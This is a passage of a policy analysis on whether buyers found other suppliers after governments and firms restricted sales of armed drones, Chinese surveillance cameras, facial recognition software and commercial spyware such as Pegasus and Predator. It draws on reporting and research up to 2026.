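The MTCR did influence what the substitutes could do. Türkiye is a member, and a ground station can control a Turkish TB2 from up to 185 miles (298 km) away, just under the MTCR threshold. Proliferation experts told ProPublica that the agreement had held back the spread of large systems but had missed smaller drones. A RAND report described by Breaking Defense also found it effective against large drones, though sales by non-members had eroded the effect. Buyers found substitutes quickly, but many were less capable than the drones the United States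 had withheld.

### Western parts in Turkish drones

Western governments could also have restricted the TB2's components. Wreckage from Nagorno-Karabakh contained a satellite navigation receiver from Trimble and a programmable chip from Xilinx, both American firms, as well as an Austrian-built engine and a Canadian camera. Turkish officials describe the drone as a national product, and Baykar's technology chief has put the local share of its components at 93%. Several of the foreign manufacturers expressed surprise and promised to stop the supply.

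The American parts needed no special licence. Many were commercial components of the kind used in video cameras or self-driving cars, and Türkiye, as a NATO ally, was on a list of countries pre-approved to import them. ProPublica's experts thought the United States could have restricted them.

Canada curtailed military exports to Türkiye in 2019, then let the cameras through after Turkish officials promised not to pass them on. Six months later the cameras turned up on Baykar's TB2 drones in Azerbaijan, and in October 2020 Canada suspended the permits. Baykar still obtained cameras. The German company Hensoldt told ProPublica that it supplied one version, and the Turkish firm Aselsan has been helping to equip TB2s with optical systems. Canadian cameras also appeared on TB2s in Ukraine. By the end of 2023 Baykar had built more than 500 of the drones. Canada's ban did not stop production, and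 the exporting countries never tried to control the parts jointly.

### Relaxing the rules, 2020 to 2026

In July 2020 the Trump administration decided to treat selected Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km/h, including the Predator and the Reaper, as Category II. If the MTCR had been the main obstacle to American sales, this change should have brought buyers back. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball 2020) quotes Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a think tank, who predicted that it would not open markets that China or Israel already dominated, because demand was moving towards smaller drones outside Category I.

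Within months, the administration told Congress that it had approved armed drone sales to Taiwan and the Emirates, and the Biden administration kept the new policy. But CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones. In September 2025, Al-Monitor listed the Emirates among the countries that had struggled to get the best American drones.

American sales may have recovered only weakly because customers had settled on cheaper suppliers, which is probably true of many TB2 buyers. But the Emirates, a rich and willing buyer, still had trouble getting the American drones it wanted after the presumption of denial no longer applied to them. Human rights and security reviews, congressional scrutiny and slow licensing can all block a sale that the MTCR would allow. The weak recovery is therefore poor evidence of how much demand the MTCR had diverted, because American restraint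 continued after the rule changed.

On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and began to review drone exports case by case, as it does fighter jet exports. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes a US official who wanted to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China". The change clears the way for the Reapers that Saudi Arabia requested. In August 2026 the Commerce Department also eased controls on dual-use drones. National security controls now begin at three hours of flight time instead of 30 minutes, according to *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (CPM Defence Network, 2026). The article also says that European buyers increasingly want to remove both American and Chinese equipment from their stocks because they fear the supplier could intercept or manipulate data.

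China has revised its own controls. Since 18 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for certain drones, autopilots and engines, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026).

SIPRI (2026) reports that producers are making and exporting armed drones at much higher rates than before, and that no binding agreement specifically governs them. The United States and Iran together account for 86% of military drone exports, according to SIPRI data cited in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). The United States exported the most over the past few years, but a rival, apparently Iran, exported far more in 2025. Most of the American drones went to Ukraine. Washington had not been supplying large drones there, for fear that the technology would fall into enemy hands, so the American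 total probably consists largely of small drones, many of them weapons that destroy themselves on impact. That total is not evidence that the buyers whom Washington refused in the 2010s have returned to buy Reapers.

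## Facial recognition: blacklisted Chinese makers and American firms that withdrew

Facial recognition software measures a face in a picture and looks for the closest match among stored faces. Police can run it on a photograph of a suspect or on live video from street cameras. Several governments have restricted the Chinese companies that lead the camera market, and in June 2020 three American technology companies stopped or paused sales of the software to police.

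Buyers who were refused facial recognition equipment could switch suppliers more easily than governments that were refused armed drones, because many firms make decent security cameras. Whether switching defeats a restriction depends on the restriction's purpose. A ministry that replaces a Chinese camera with a Swedish one deals with the risk that the Chinese government might watch through it, but passers-by are watched as much as before.

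### What each measure was meant to achieve

Hikvision and Dahua, both based in Hangzhou, China, are the world's two largest makers of security cameras. Section 889 of the US defence act for 2019 bars the federal government from buying equipment from them or from three other Chinese firms, Huawei, ZTE and Hytera. Representative Vicky Hartzler, who proposed the camera ban, wanted to ensure that China "cannot create a video surveillance network within federal agencies", according to the *NDAA Video Surveillance Ban / Blacklists Guide* (2020) from IPVM, a trade publication that covers the camera industry. The Wall Street Journal had found Hikvision cameras at an army base in her district.

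Since August 2019 the law has barred federal agencies from buying the equipment. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from signing contracts with companies that use it, even if the contract has nothing to do with cameras. IPVM gives the example of a Japanese builder that monitors staff in its Tokyo office with Hikvision cameras and so cannot work for the State Department. The law also stops recipients of federal grants from spending the money on such equipment, as EAC's *What is Section 889 of the FY 2019 NDAA?* (2022) explains. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), the government adopted the contractor rule because whoever controls the equipment might steal sensitive data or disrupt contractors on whom agencies rely.

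The Federal Register's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers 28 organisations added that October. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, where China has detained Uighurs and other Muslim minorities on a mass scale. The other eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua and the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The committee that made the additions cited all 28 organisations' part in repression, arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang, and did not mention spying on Americans. A listing cuts a firm off from American parts but does not stop anyone from buying its products.

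In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, extended the restrictions beyond Section 889 to the private market. Most electronic devices need its authorisation to be sold in the United States, and on security grounds it stopped authorising new models from the blacklisted makers. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera the ban formally covers only certain uses, such as policing, government buildings and critical infrastructure. But the FCC won't authorise a maker's new models for other uses until it has approved that maker's plan for keeping its products out of the banned ones. It has approved no plans, partly because a court threw out its definition of critical infrastructure in 2024, so in practice no new model from these firms has entered the American market.

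Models authorised before November 2022 stayed on sale until the summer of 2026. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), the agency then banned the import and marketing of these older models too. The ban took effect on 16 July, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The order leaves existing authorisations in place, dealers may still import an old Hikvision model for a shop or a home, and the ban on use at critical infrastructure is suspended until the FCC writes a new definition. FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), from a think tank that had argued for the ban, overstates the order by describing it as covering virtually all the blacklisted firms' equipment and revoking their authorisations. Hikvision is challenging the FCC's power to limit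 existing authorisations, but Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* reports that the appeal judges seemed unpersuaded.

In November 2022 the British government told departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the maker was subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese companies to assist the intelligence services. In February 2023 an audit by an Australian senator, James Paterson, found more than 900 Hikvision and Dahua devices in government buildings, and the defence minister promised to remove those on defence sites. Both governments gave security as the reason. Some British MPs had also wanted a ban because of Hikvision's role in Xinjiang, but switching brands would serve that aim only if the lost sales hurt the company.

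| Measure | Whom it binds | Stated aim | What switching means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, in force 2019–2020 | US agencies, contractors and grant recipients | Prevent spying and disruption | An agency that buys another brand has done what Congress wanted |
| Entity List, October 2019 | Sellers of American goods to the listed firms and police | Stop American goods from aiding repression in Xinjiang | A firm that finds parts elsewhere defeats the measure |
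| FCC rules, 2022 and 2026 | Importers and dealers | Protect American networks | A customer who buys another brand has done what the FCC wanted |
| British and Australian removals | Government sites | Prevent spying | A site that gets another brand has done what ministers wanted |

### Buyers changed brands, slowly and not completely

Alternative suppliers were ready to sell to buyers. IPVM's guide refers contractors to a list of compliant makers. A commenter on the guide from the German manufacturer Geutebrück asked for the company to be added to the list, because federal customers made up a large part of its American business. Honeywell, an American brand that had resold Dahua cameras, also sold a line made by Vivotek, a Taiwanese firm outside the ban. In the FCC's 2026 proceeding, CTIA, the wireless industry's lobby group, said experience since the blacklisting had shown that alternatives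 were available.

The opponents were mostly small dealers, 22 of whom sent the same template letter. One said that all of its revenue came from Hikvision products, and another held $500,000 of them in stock. They argued that the ban would cost them money. Cameras of comparable quality exist but often cost more, so a shop or school may install fewer. Nobody has published a count of cameras before and after the bans. Federal buildings need cameras whatever the price, so they probably replace nearly all of the banned ones.

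Some of the new suppliers were also Chinese. Section 889 covers only five firms, so an agency worried about Chinese cameras in general gained little by moving from Hikvision to a competitor such as Uniview. IPVM pointed out in 2020 that Hartzler's reasoning applied to every Chinese maker, because the intelligence law covers them all. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the FCC's list has since grown from specific high-risk suppliers to entire classes of foreign-made technology. Recent additions include foreign drones and routers. A category ban also stops buyers from switching to a similar supplier in the same category, but it shuts out suppliers nobody suspected.

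Relabelled cameras were a harder problem because dozens of other companies sold Hikvision and Dahua equipment under their own names. Section 889 covers this equipment whatever the label, but a purchasing officer who sees only the label may not know who made it. In December 2021 TechCrunch and IPVM reported that at least three federal agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration and the army, had bought video equipment from Lorex, which Dahua then owned. The purchases came to thousands of dollars, so they are evidence of weak checks more than of a large hidden trade.

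State and local governments bought far more, and mostly legally, because Section 889 does not apply when they spend their own money. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found at least 1,681 state and local bodies that had bought equipment or services from the five firms between 2015 and 2021. Some of those purchases came before the ban, and some were of phones or network equipment. But for several years, towns could legally install cameras that federal offices had to remove.

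The chips inside cameras were another gap. Many cheap cameras from other brands run on processors from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Section 889 has kept those cameras out of federal purchases since 2019, but the FCC did not extend its own rules to such components until 13 October 2026. Nine days later it blocked a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera because they contained HiSilicon chips (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). Private buyers who had switched away from Hikvision could have spent four years buying Huawei's chips inside other brands' cameras.

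Owners were slow to remove existing cameras. Bloomberg reported in July 2019, weeks before the federal purchasing ban began, that the security firm Forescout could still detect at least 1,700 Hikvision and Dahua cameras on networks where they were supposed to be gone. Agencies often did not know which cameras they had. Contractors could apply for waivers that ran until August 2022 if they submitted a plan to phase out the equipment. In Britain, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament in November 2025 that removal from sensitive sites was complete, three years after the order to stop installing the cameras. Police stations, hospitals, schools and councils outside that category had no deadline for removal. American owners have none either, since the FCC's 2026 ban lets them keep using cameras they already have.

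A security camera can last for many years, so a ban on new purchases reduces the number in use only as fast as the old ones fail. That is too slow for governments that believed their cameras were leaking data, and Britain's three-year removal covered only the sites its government worried about most.

### Where the blacklisted makers sold instead

Hikvision's overseas sales have almost doubled since 2018, the last full year before it was added to the Entity List, although the list was supposed to hurt the companies themselves. Hikvision (2026) reported overseas sales of RMB 27.22 billion ($3.81 billion) in 2025 and singled out emerging markets for sustained growth. In 2018 it sold about RMB 14 billion abroad, out of a total just under RMB 50 billion. The rest of the business has also almost doubled, so the foreign share of revenue has hardly moved, from some 28% to 29%. The 2025 figure seems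 to leave out foreign sales of newer product lines that Hikvision reports separately, so growth abroad may have been somewhat faster.

Hikvision's total revenue rose about 86% over the seven years, whereas the average firm on the Entity List lost more than half its revenue relative to unlisted firms. Hikvision's gross margin reached 49% in the first quarter of 2026. If worse or more expensive components were harming its products, its revenue or margin would probably show some sign of it. The company spent RMB 11.75 billion on research in 2025, more than enough to redesign cameras around other chips.

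The listing may still have reduced Hikvision's revenue, which grew by almost a fifth in 2018 but by only 0.01% in 2025. Since foreign sales rose in 2025, sales in China must have fallen. An American blacklist is an unlikely cause of that, and weak spending by Chinese local governments is a better explanation. The accounts combine any sales Hikvision lost in the United States with those it gained in other foreign markets, so they show that its overseas business did not collapse, but not how large it would have become without the bans.

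The face-recognition developers had less to fall back on. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong share sale in December 2021, when the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, but completed the sale less than three weeks later with more money from Chinese state-backed funds. Megvii and Yitu eventually gave up their plans to list in Shanghai. American restrictions were only one of their difficulties, since both had been losing money heavily.

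None of this much affected the police in Xinjiang, who could buy cameras from Hikvision and software from SenseTime both before and after October 2019.

### Which governments buy from China, and when

If American firms refuse to sell surveillance systems to a repressive government, does it buy from China? Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected the best available data on the trade in surveillance AI. They began with 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and confirmed 313 export deals from them. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the firms involved and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Software picked out likely deals and a person checked each one. The final dataset contains 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021.

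Among the hundred largest economies, China made 238 of the deals and the United States 211. China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. A comparison with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and lasers, tested whether this was specific to surveillance or just reflected China's size as an exporter. For each pair of countries, it looked only at whether one sold the other anything at all in each category. After accounting for distance and the size of both economies, China was no more likely than other countries to export the other products. Its chance of selling surveillance AI to a given country was 47 percentage points higher than that comparison would predict.

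Autocracies and weak democracies were the more likely customers. Their chance of buying surveillance AI from China exceeded that of mature democracies by about 22 points, again measured against China's other high-technology exports, although the margin of error stretches from about 2 points to 42. American exports had no such tilt. The plain averages are less dramatic than this suggests, since mature democracies bought from China as well:

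| Average number of deals per importing country | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The timing of purchases is better evidence of why governments buy. In autocracies and weak democracies, a year with political unrest one standard deviation above the norm raised the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal that same year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Some versions of the estimate are barely statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the simplest version falls just short of it. Yet Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in the years before the unrest, in purchases from the United States, in purchases of China's other advanced products, or among mature democracies. Governments that buy during unrest probably want the equipment for dealing with protesters.

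The study offers evidence on whether American restraint sent these buyers to China. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had published policies against such sales, and the first dates from 2018, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis on deals made before then. China's tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies was smaller but still present, and American exports leaned, if anything, more towards mature democracies than they did later. Since the refusals came later, they cannot explain this pattern. The test is rough because it excludes more than half the deals, but it is a better check than the drone trade allows.

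A likelier explanation is the support that firms received from Chinese police forces, which bought huge quantities of face-recognition software and gave the suppliers access to government video for training it. Earlier work by the same researchers found that firms with these police contracts were more likely to export afterwards. The industry would have grown whether or not American sellers left the market.

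The data end in 2021, two years after the Entity List additions, and the study did not test whether the additions changed Chinese exports. The data count announced deals, not cameras, and contract values are known for only about one deal in twenty. The "surveillance AI" category also covers more than facial recognition. One deal, for example, is an Israeli company's sale of digital forensics to Brazil's federal police. The study can still establish that autocratic buyers had a large alternative supplier before any American firm withdrew.

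It is also hard to show that the cameras themselves keep autocrats in power. Of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI in periods of high unrest, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 others. These samples are tiny, and the governments buying the AI were also weakening elections and buying Chinese arms at the time. Similar governments that bought from the United States during unrest saw a comparable decline in their institutions, though that estimate is less precise. Beraja and colleagues interpret both the purchases and the decline as results of the same drive for control.

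### June 2020: three American firms step back

George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May 2020 set off protests across the United States and criticism of police practices, including the use of facial recognition. On 8 June IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service, which it has since extended indefinitely. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

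The American firms that withdrew gave up very little business. Microsoft said it had no police departments as customers, and it had already turned down a Californian agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped, so its withdrawal left no lost police sales for other sellers to replace. IBM had worked on video analysis with the New York police years before, but press reports when it withdrew described its face-recognition business as a minor source of revenue.

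Of the American firms that withdrew, Amazon had the most to lose, though still not much. Its best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid a few dollars a month to search several hundred thousand booking photographs. Orlando's police had tested the service and dropped it in 2019. Amazon never published a list of police users, so there may have been others. Washington County suspended its programme after Amazon's announcement, one of the few documented cases of a buyer going without.

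Amazon's low price is the best reason to think the withdrawals mattered more than the number of contracts suggests. Any small department with an Amazon account could have built a face search for a few dollars. If Amazon had kept selling, the technology might have spread to departments that would never have paid a specialist. This effect can't be measured. But small departments did have another cheap option, because Clearview AI was offering free trials.

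The specialists that dominated police facial recognition all stayed in the market, so a department that wanted face search in July 2020 could buy it from the same firms as in May. NEC of Japan and the French company Idemia sold matching software, and DataWorks Plus, an American firm, built police systems around software from NEC and others. The firms that left did not offer better quality. NEC and Idemia have ranked among the most accurate developers in tests run by the US government's standards institute, and Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for those tests.

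IBM's exit was also narrower than it sounded. In 2023 it won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise, which concerned general-purpose software and mass surveillance.

### Clearview AI, the supplier without a ready substitute

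Clearview AI, a New York start-up, had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. An officer uploads a stranger's photo and gets back matching images with links to the pages they came from. Older systems search mugshots or driving licences, so they cannot identify someone the authorities have never photographed. Clearview can, and in that respect it offers police more than anything IBM, Amazon or Microsoft had sold them.

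Clearview's business with the federal government has grown since 2020. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, signed a contract with the company worth about $3.75 million in September 2025. A leaked document from 2026 lists dozens of surveillance tools available to ICE officials, including facial recognition apps, according to Techdirt, which also notes the agency's spending on Clearview. The Bureau of Indian Affairs has also adopted Clearview for a unit that investigates missing and murdered Native Americans. The unit wants to identify and find missing people, victims and suspects across the country (Will, 2026, *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*).

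The Bureau's purchase also gives some indication of how replaceable Clearview is. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the unit had the software running months before it published a notice for six accounts. The notice was "sole-source", meaning that the agency intended to buy from one named company without competition. Agencies use such notices to save time, and they have good reason to describe a favoured product as unique. Here the description is at least plausible, because a rival would need an equally large photograph collection, and most large websites now try to stop companies from copying their photographs.

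That makes Clearview a better test of supplier restrictions than the three firms that left, and courts and regulators have restricted it in several ways. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed not to sell its database to most private businesses in the United States, or to any public body in Illinois for five years. Illinois police could still use other systems. Chicago's police still had a DataWorks system, in use since 2013, but it searched mugshots, so they lost Clearview's wider search.

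In 2022 Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million over its collection of photographs and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview was still contesting this in October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that a deletion order could put it out of business. A company in litigation has reason to exaggerate the harm, and Clearview has kept its American customers throughout four years of dispute. But the argument suggests that the product is vulnerable to limits on collecting photographs. Police who lose access to one vendor's algorithm switch to another vendor, but a rule against collection would affect every vendor that relies on copied photographs.

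### City bans and borrowed searches

San Francisco became the first large American city to ban police use of facial recognition in May 2019, and Boston, Portland, Austin, Minneapolis and New Orleans followed by early 2021. These bans apply to facial recognition from any supplier, so an officer cannot get round one by switching suppliers, but can do so by finding someone outside the city to run the search.

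The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Austin officers had received the results of at least 13 facial recognition searches from a neighbouring police department since their city's ban. San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five, and the department said that none had produced a match.

Those numbers are small compared with likely demand. New York's police, who have no ban, handled 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019, a little more than one per thousand residents. At that rate Austin, with just under a million people, would have run about 1,100 a year, or roughly 4,000 between its ban and the Post's report. The 13 known searches would be about 0.3% of that. The comparison is crude, because New York's unit is unusually busy and the Post could count only requests that left a record. But even if officers made fifty times as many searches without recording them,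 the ban would have prevented more than four-fifths of the expected searches.

In 2022, the New Orleans city council relaxed its ban on facial recognition to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes, but it still prohibited tracking people through live video. Project NOLA, a private non-profit group, ran its own network of cameras with face recognition and sent live alerts to officers' phones. This gave the police the prohibited capability for about two years without their buying anything. The police chief paused the alerts in 2025 as the Post was preparing to report on them.

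Federal agencies may now give more local police access to facial recognition. ICE officers already use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that runs on NEC software and identifies people from a picture taken in the street. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reports a plan to give the agency's face-recognition tool to thousands of police officers. Local officers with the app could run searches themselves instead of asking a neighbouring department, even in cities that have bought no facial recognition software.

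## Spyware: what happened after NSO Group and Intellexa were blacklisted

Private companies sell commercial spyware to governments, which use it to break into phones remotely and copy messages, photographs and location records, or to switch on the microphone. The most advanced products work even if the target never clicks on anything. The best-known spyware is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group.

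A handful of firms can supply dozens of governments because most of the cost is in finding a way into a phone. An attack on a modern phone usually combines several flaws unknown to its maker, and few people can find them. Many states lack such specialists and turn to the market, according to *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. A method that works on one iPhone works on most iPhones with the same software, so a vendor can spread the cost over many customers. In mid-2021 NSO reported 60 customers in 40 countries.

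Spyware also stops working quickly without updates, because Apple and Google keep repairing the flaws it depends on and the vendor has to keep finding new ones. The vendor may also run part of the system. Amnesty International says that NSO operates the servers that deliver Pegasus, according to Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*. NSO insists that only its customers operate the system. Paragon, a rival vendor founded in Israel, says its spyware stops working about 12 hours after essential updates end, as Sandvik (2026) reports in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*. A factory can keep an old lathe running for years and a shop can keep its banned cameras, but a spyware customer whose vendor fails soon has to find another one or go without.

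### The American measures, 2021 to 2024

In July 2021 an international group of newspapers reported that governments had used NSO's Pegasus spyware against journalists, activists and politicians. The Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List that November, along with another Israeli spyware maker, Candiru, and two other firms. NSO replied that its work supported American security "by preventing terrorism and crime", according to OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer* (2021). The FBI had tested Pegasus until earlier that year.

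| Date | Measure | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | NSO and Candiru join the Entity List | Unlicensed American goods, software and technology reaching the firms |
| March 2023 | Executive Order 14093 | Federal agencies using commercial spyware that poses security or human rights risks |
| July 2023 | Intellexa companies join the Entity List | The same as for NSO |
| March and September 2024 | Treasury sanctions on Intellexa companies and people | Almost any business between Americans and those sanctioned |

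Intellexa sells spyware called Predator. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes Intellexa as a web of holding companies and vendors, which is why the government had to name several companies at once.

The Treasury sanctions were the harshest of these measures. They froze assets under American control, and foreign banks often drop sanctioned customers for fear of losing access to dollars. The 2023 order names no firm. Instead, it bars agencies from using any commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States, or that foreign governments are likely to misuse.

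### What NSO lost

NSO came close to collapse. Within three weeks of the listing, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on about $500 million of debt. The Financial Times later reported that NSO needed an emergency loan to pay staff that November. In August 2022 it laid off about 100 people and its chief executive stepped down. L3Harris, an American defence contractor, had discussed buying NSO's hacking tools that summer but withdrew after the White House objected. According to testimony in a 2025 trial, NSO had $5.1 million in cash at the end of 2024, after losing $12 million that year.

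NSO also lost customers. It had 60 in mid-2021, and in June 2022 its lawyer told the European Parliament that it had fewer than 50. Nobody has published which customers left or what, if anything, they bought instead.

The listing probably hurt NSO, and Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that it significantly damaged the company's finances. But NSO had other problems. Its debt dated from a 2019 buyout that valued the company at about $1 billion, and the 2021 revelations would have frightened some customers and lenders anyway. Israel also cut the number of countries eligible for its cyber exports from 102 to 37 in November 2021, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco were among those it dropped. The American listing may have prompted that decision, but the Israeli rule affected buyers differently because it covered every Israeli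 vendor. A Gulf government that Israel had dropped could not simply move from NSO to another law-abiding Israeli vendor.

Technology companies also put pressure on NSO. WhatsApp sued it in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 users, and in 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut the damages to $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business, and it has appealed. The order binds only NSO, whereas fixing a flaw in a phone's software shuts out every vendor that relied on it. Reuters reported that one Apple fix in September 2021 disabled the tools of both NSO and QuaDream, a smaller Israeli competitor.

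Pegasus, NSO Group's spyware, still worked for at least one customer five years after the company was blacklisted. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found with high confidence that someone had used it in 2026 to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supports Serbia's student protest movement. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) adds that at least 14 people in Serbia were targeted with advanced spyware that year, around the time of local elections in March.

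### Paragon and the American market

The 2023 order gave vendors a reason to make themselves acceptable to Washington. Paragon, founded in 2019, had already been presenting itself as a supplier to the United States and allied democracies. According to Wikipedia's entry *Paragon Solutions*, it reportedly hired WestExec Advisors, a well-connected Washington consultancy, in its first year and an American law firm in 2023. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the US Drug Enforcement Administration was using Paragon's spyware, Graphite. The agency was thus a customer of Paragon after another part of the government had blacklisted its Israeli competitor NSO Group.

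As with the camera bans, whether that counts as a failure depends on the aim. Buying from Paragon was acceptable if Washington only wanted agencies to avoid a vendor whose product had turned up on American officials' phones. If it wanted less phone hacking, the purchase offset some of the blacklist's effect. That effect may have been small, since no evidence suggests that the Drug Enforcement Administration would otherwise have bought Pegasus.

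Paragon's promise to choose its customers carefully reduced supply in one sense, because governments it turned away could not use it to replace NSO. But choosing democracies as customers did not prevent abuse. In January 2025 WhatsApp revealed that Paragon's customers had targeted about 90 WhatsApp users. Citizen Lab confirmed attacks on two journalists and two activists in Italy, whose domestic and foreign intelligence services were both customers. Paragon cancelled both contracts. Sandvik, relaying an investigation by Wired, writes that the company has no technical way to know when customers misuse Graphite, or to cut them off when they do. If the 12-hour figure is right, Paragon could effectively cut off a customer by withholding updates. The more serious weakness is that Paragon has to learn of misuse from somebody else.

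Sale prices give a rough idea of where the business went. An American investor bought Paragon in December 2024 for a reported $500 million, with another $400 million to follow if it met its targets, according to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). When American investors took over NSO less than a year later, they reportedly put in tens of millions. Paragon's price partly reflected hopes of American contracts, so these figures cannot be used to calculate a replacement rate. They suggest that investors expected the trade to move toward vendors that Washington tolerated.

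### Predator after the sanctions

Intellexa's customers also kept or regained access to its spyware, Predator. Recorded Future, an American security company that tracks Predator's servers, saw much of the network become inactive after the sanctions of March 2024. By September it had found new servers, with signs of customers in Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2025 it found signs of another customer in Mozambique, and Amnesty reported an attempt to hack a human rights lawyer in Pakistan. In December 2025, Google wrote that Intellexa was still selling, and linked it to 15 previously unknown software flaws since 2021.

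Comparing Predator's servers before and after the sanctions can mislead, because a vendor that researchers have just exposed will move its servers whether or not a government sanctions it. Researchers may also take months to find the new ones. The quiet period of about six months is therefore an upper limit on how long the sanctions interrupted Predator. The sanctions may still have raised Intellexa's costs or deterred new customers, but nobody outside the company knows how its sales changed.

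Some substitutes were much weaker than Pegasus or Predator. First Wap, a company in Jakarta, tracks where phones are, which reveals far less than reading everything on them. Uren (2025) argues in *Small Beer Surveillance Firms Escape Crackdown, for Now* that the crackdown has hurt the big vendors while firms like First Wap still offer unethical services. Serbian authorities have used a home-grown program, NoviSpy, that Amnesty first described in 2024. Installing it required physical access to the phone, which rules out secret attacks on people abroad. Starks (2026) reports in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that a 2026 investigation found a variant of NoviSpy alongside Pegasus. Serbia apparently used the local tool to supplement the imported one.

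### People and company names move easily

A spyware company consists mostly of skilled people, who can leave. Two former NSO employees helped found QuaDream in 2016, and an early NSO investor backed Candiru. Both firms predate the blacklist, so it cannot have caused those moves, though NSO's layoffs may have encouraged other moves. Former staff do not always stay in the spyware trade. Shalev Hulio, who left as NSO's chief executive in 2022, then founded a company that sells cyber defence.

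QuaDream, which was never on the Entity List, closed in April 2023, days after Citizen Lab and Microsoft published evidence of its attacks. Exposure and Israel's tighter export rules seem to have been enough to put a small vendor out of business, whereas NSO and Intellexa survived formal American measures.

Vendors also change their names. Candiru has had several, and its registered name is now Saito Tech. The Italian vendor Hacking Team became Memento Labs. Both changes came before the American blacklisting of November 2021, so the vendors were hiding from publicity, customers' enemies or competitors. But renaming weakens any measure that depends on naming a company, because officials must keep track of the new names.

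Middlemen cause a similar problem, because a blacklist that covers only the maker leaves them free to keep operating. Roberts and colleagues distinguish brokers, who typically sell a single component such as a software flaw, from resellers, who package a finished product with training and support. Resellers often work from countries with lax rules. The Italian company RCS Lab, for example, helped Hacking Team sell to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan from as early as 2012. According to *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), middlemen have enabled some sales that export controls would otherwise have prevented.

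### What the Mythical Beasts project counted

The Atlantic Council's Mythical Beasts project is the best public attempt to measure the spyware market. Its researchers searched company registers, court records, leaks, press reports and the work of civil society groups. They included a vendor if it advertised spyware, if credible public reporting described it as selling spyware, or if documents showed that it did. They also added the investors, suppliers, holding companies, subsidiaries, partners and individuals connected with each vendor. The project's two editions, both titled *Mythical Beasts*, are Atlantic Council (2024) and Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025), which has the newest full count.

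| | First edition, 1992–2023 | Second edition, 1992–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entities of all kinds | 435 | 561 |
| Countries | 42 | 46 |
| US investors | 11 (12 before a correction) | 31 |

Of the original 435 entities, 49 were vendors, and the second edition added four more. Its 130 new entries include 55 individuals and 34 investors. Only 43 of the 130 were established in 2024. Many of the others, including ten resellers and brokers in Mexico that had been operating since at least 2011, had existed for years before the researchers found them. Much of the rise from 435 to 561 entities therefore reflects a better search and is weak evidence of growth.

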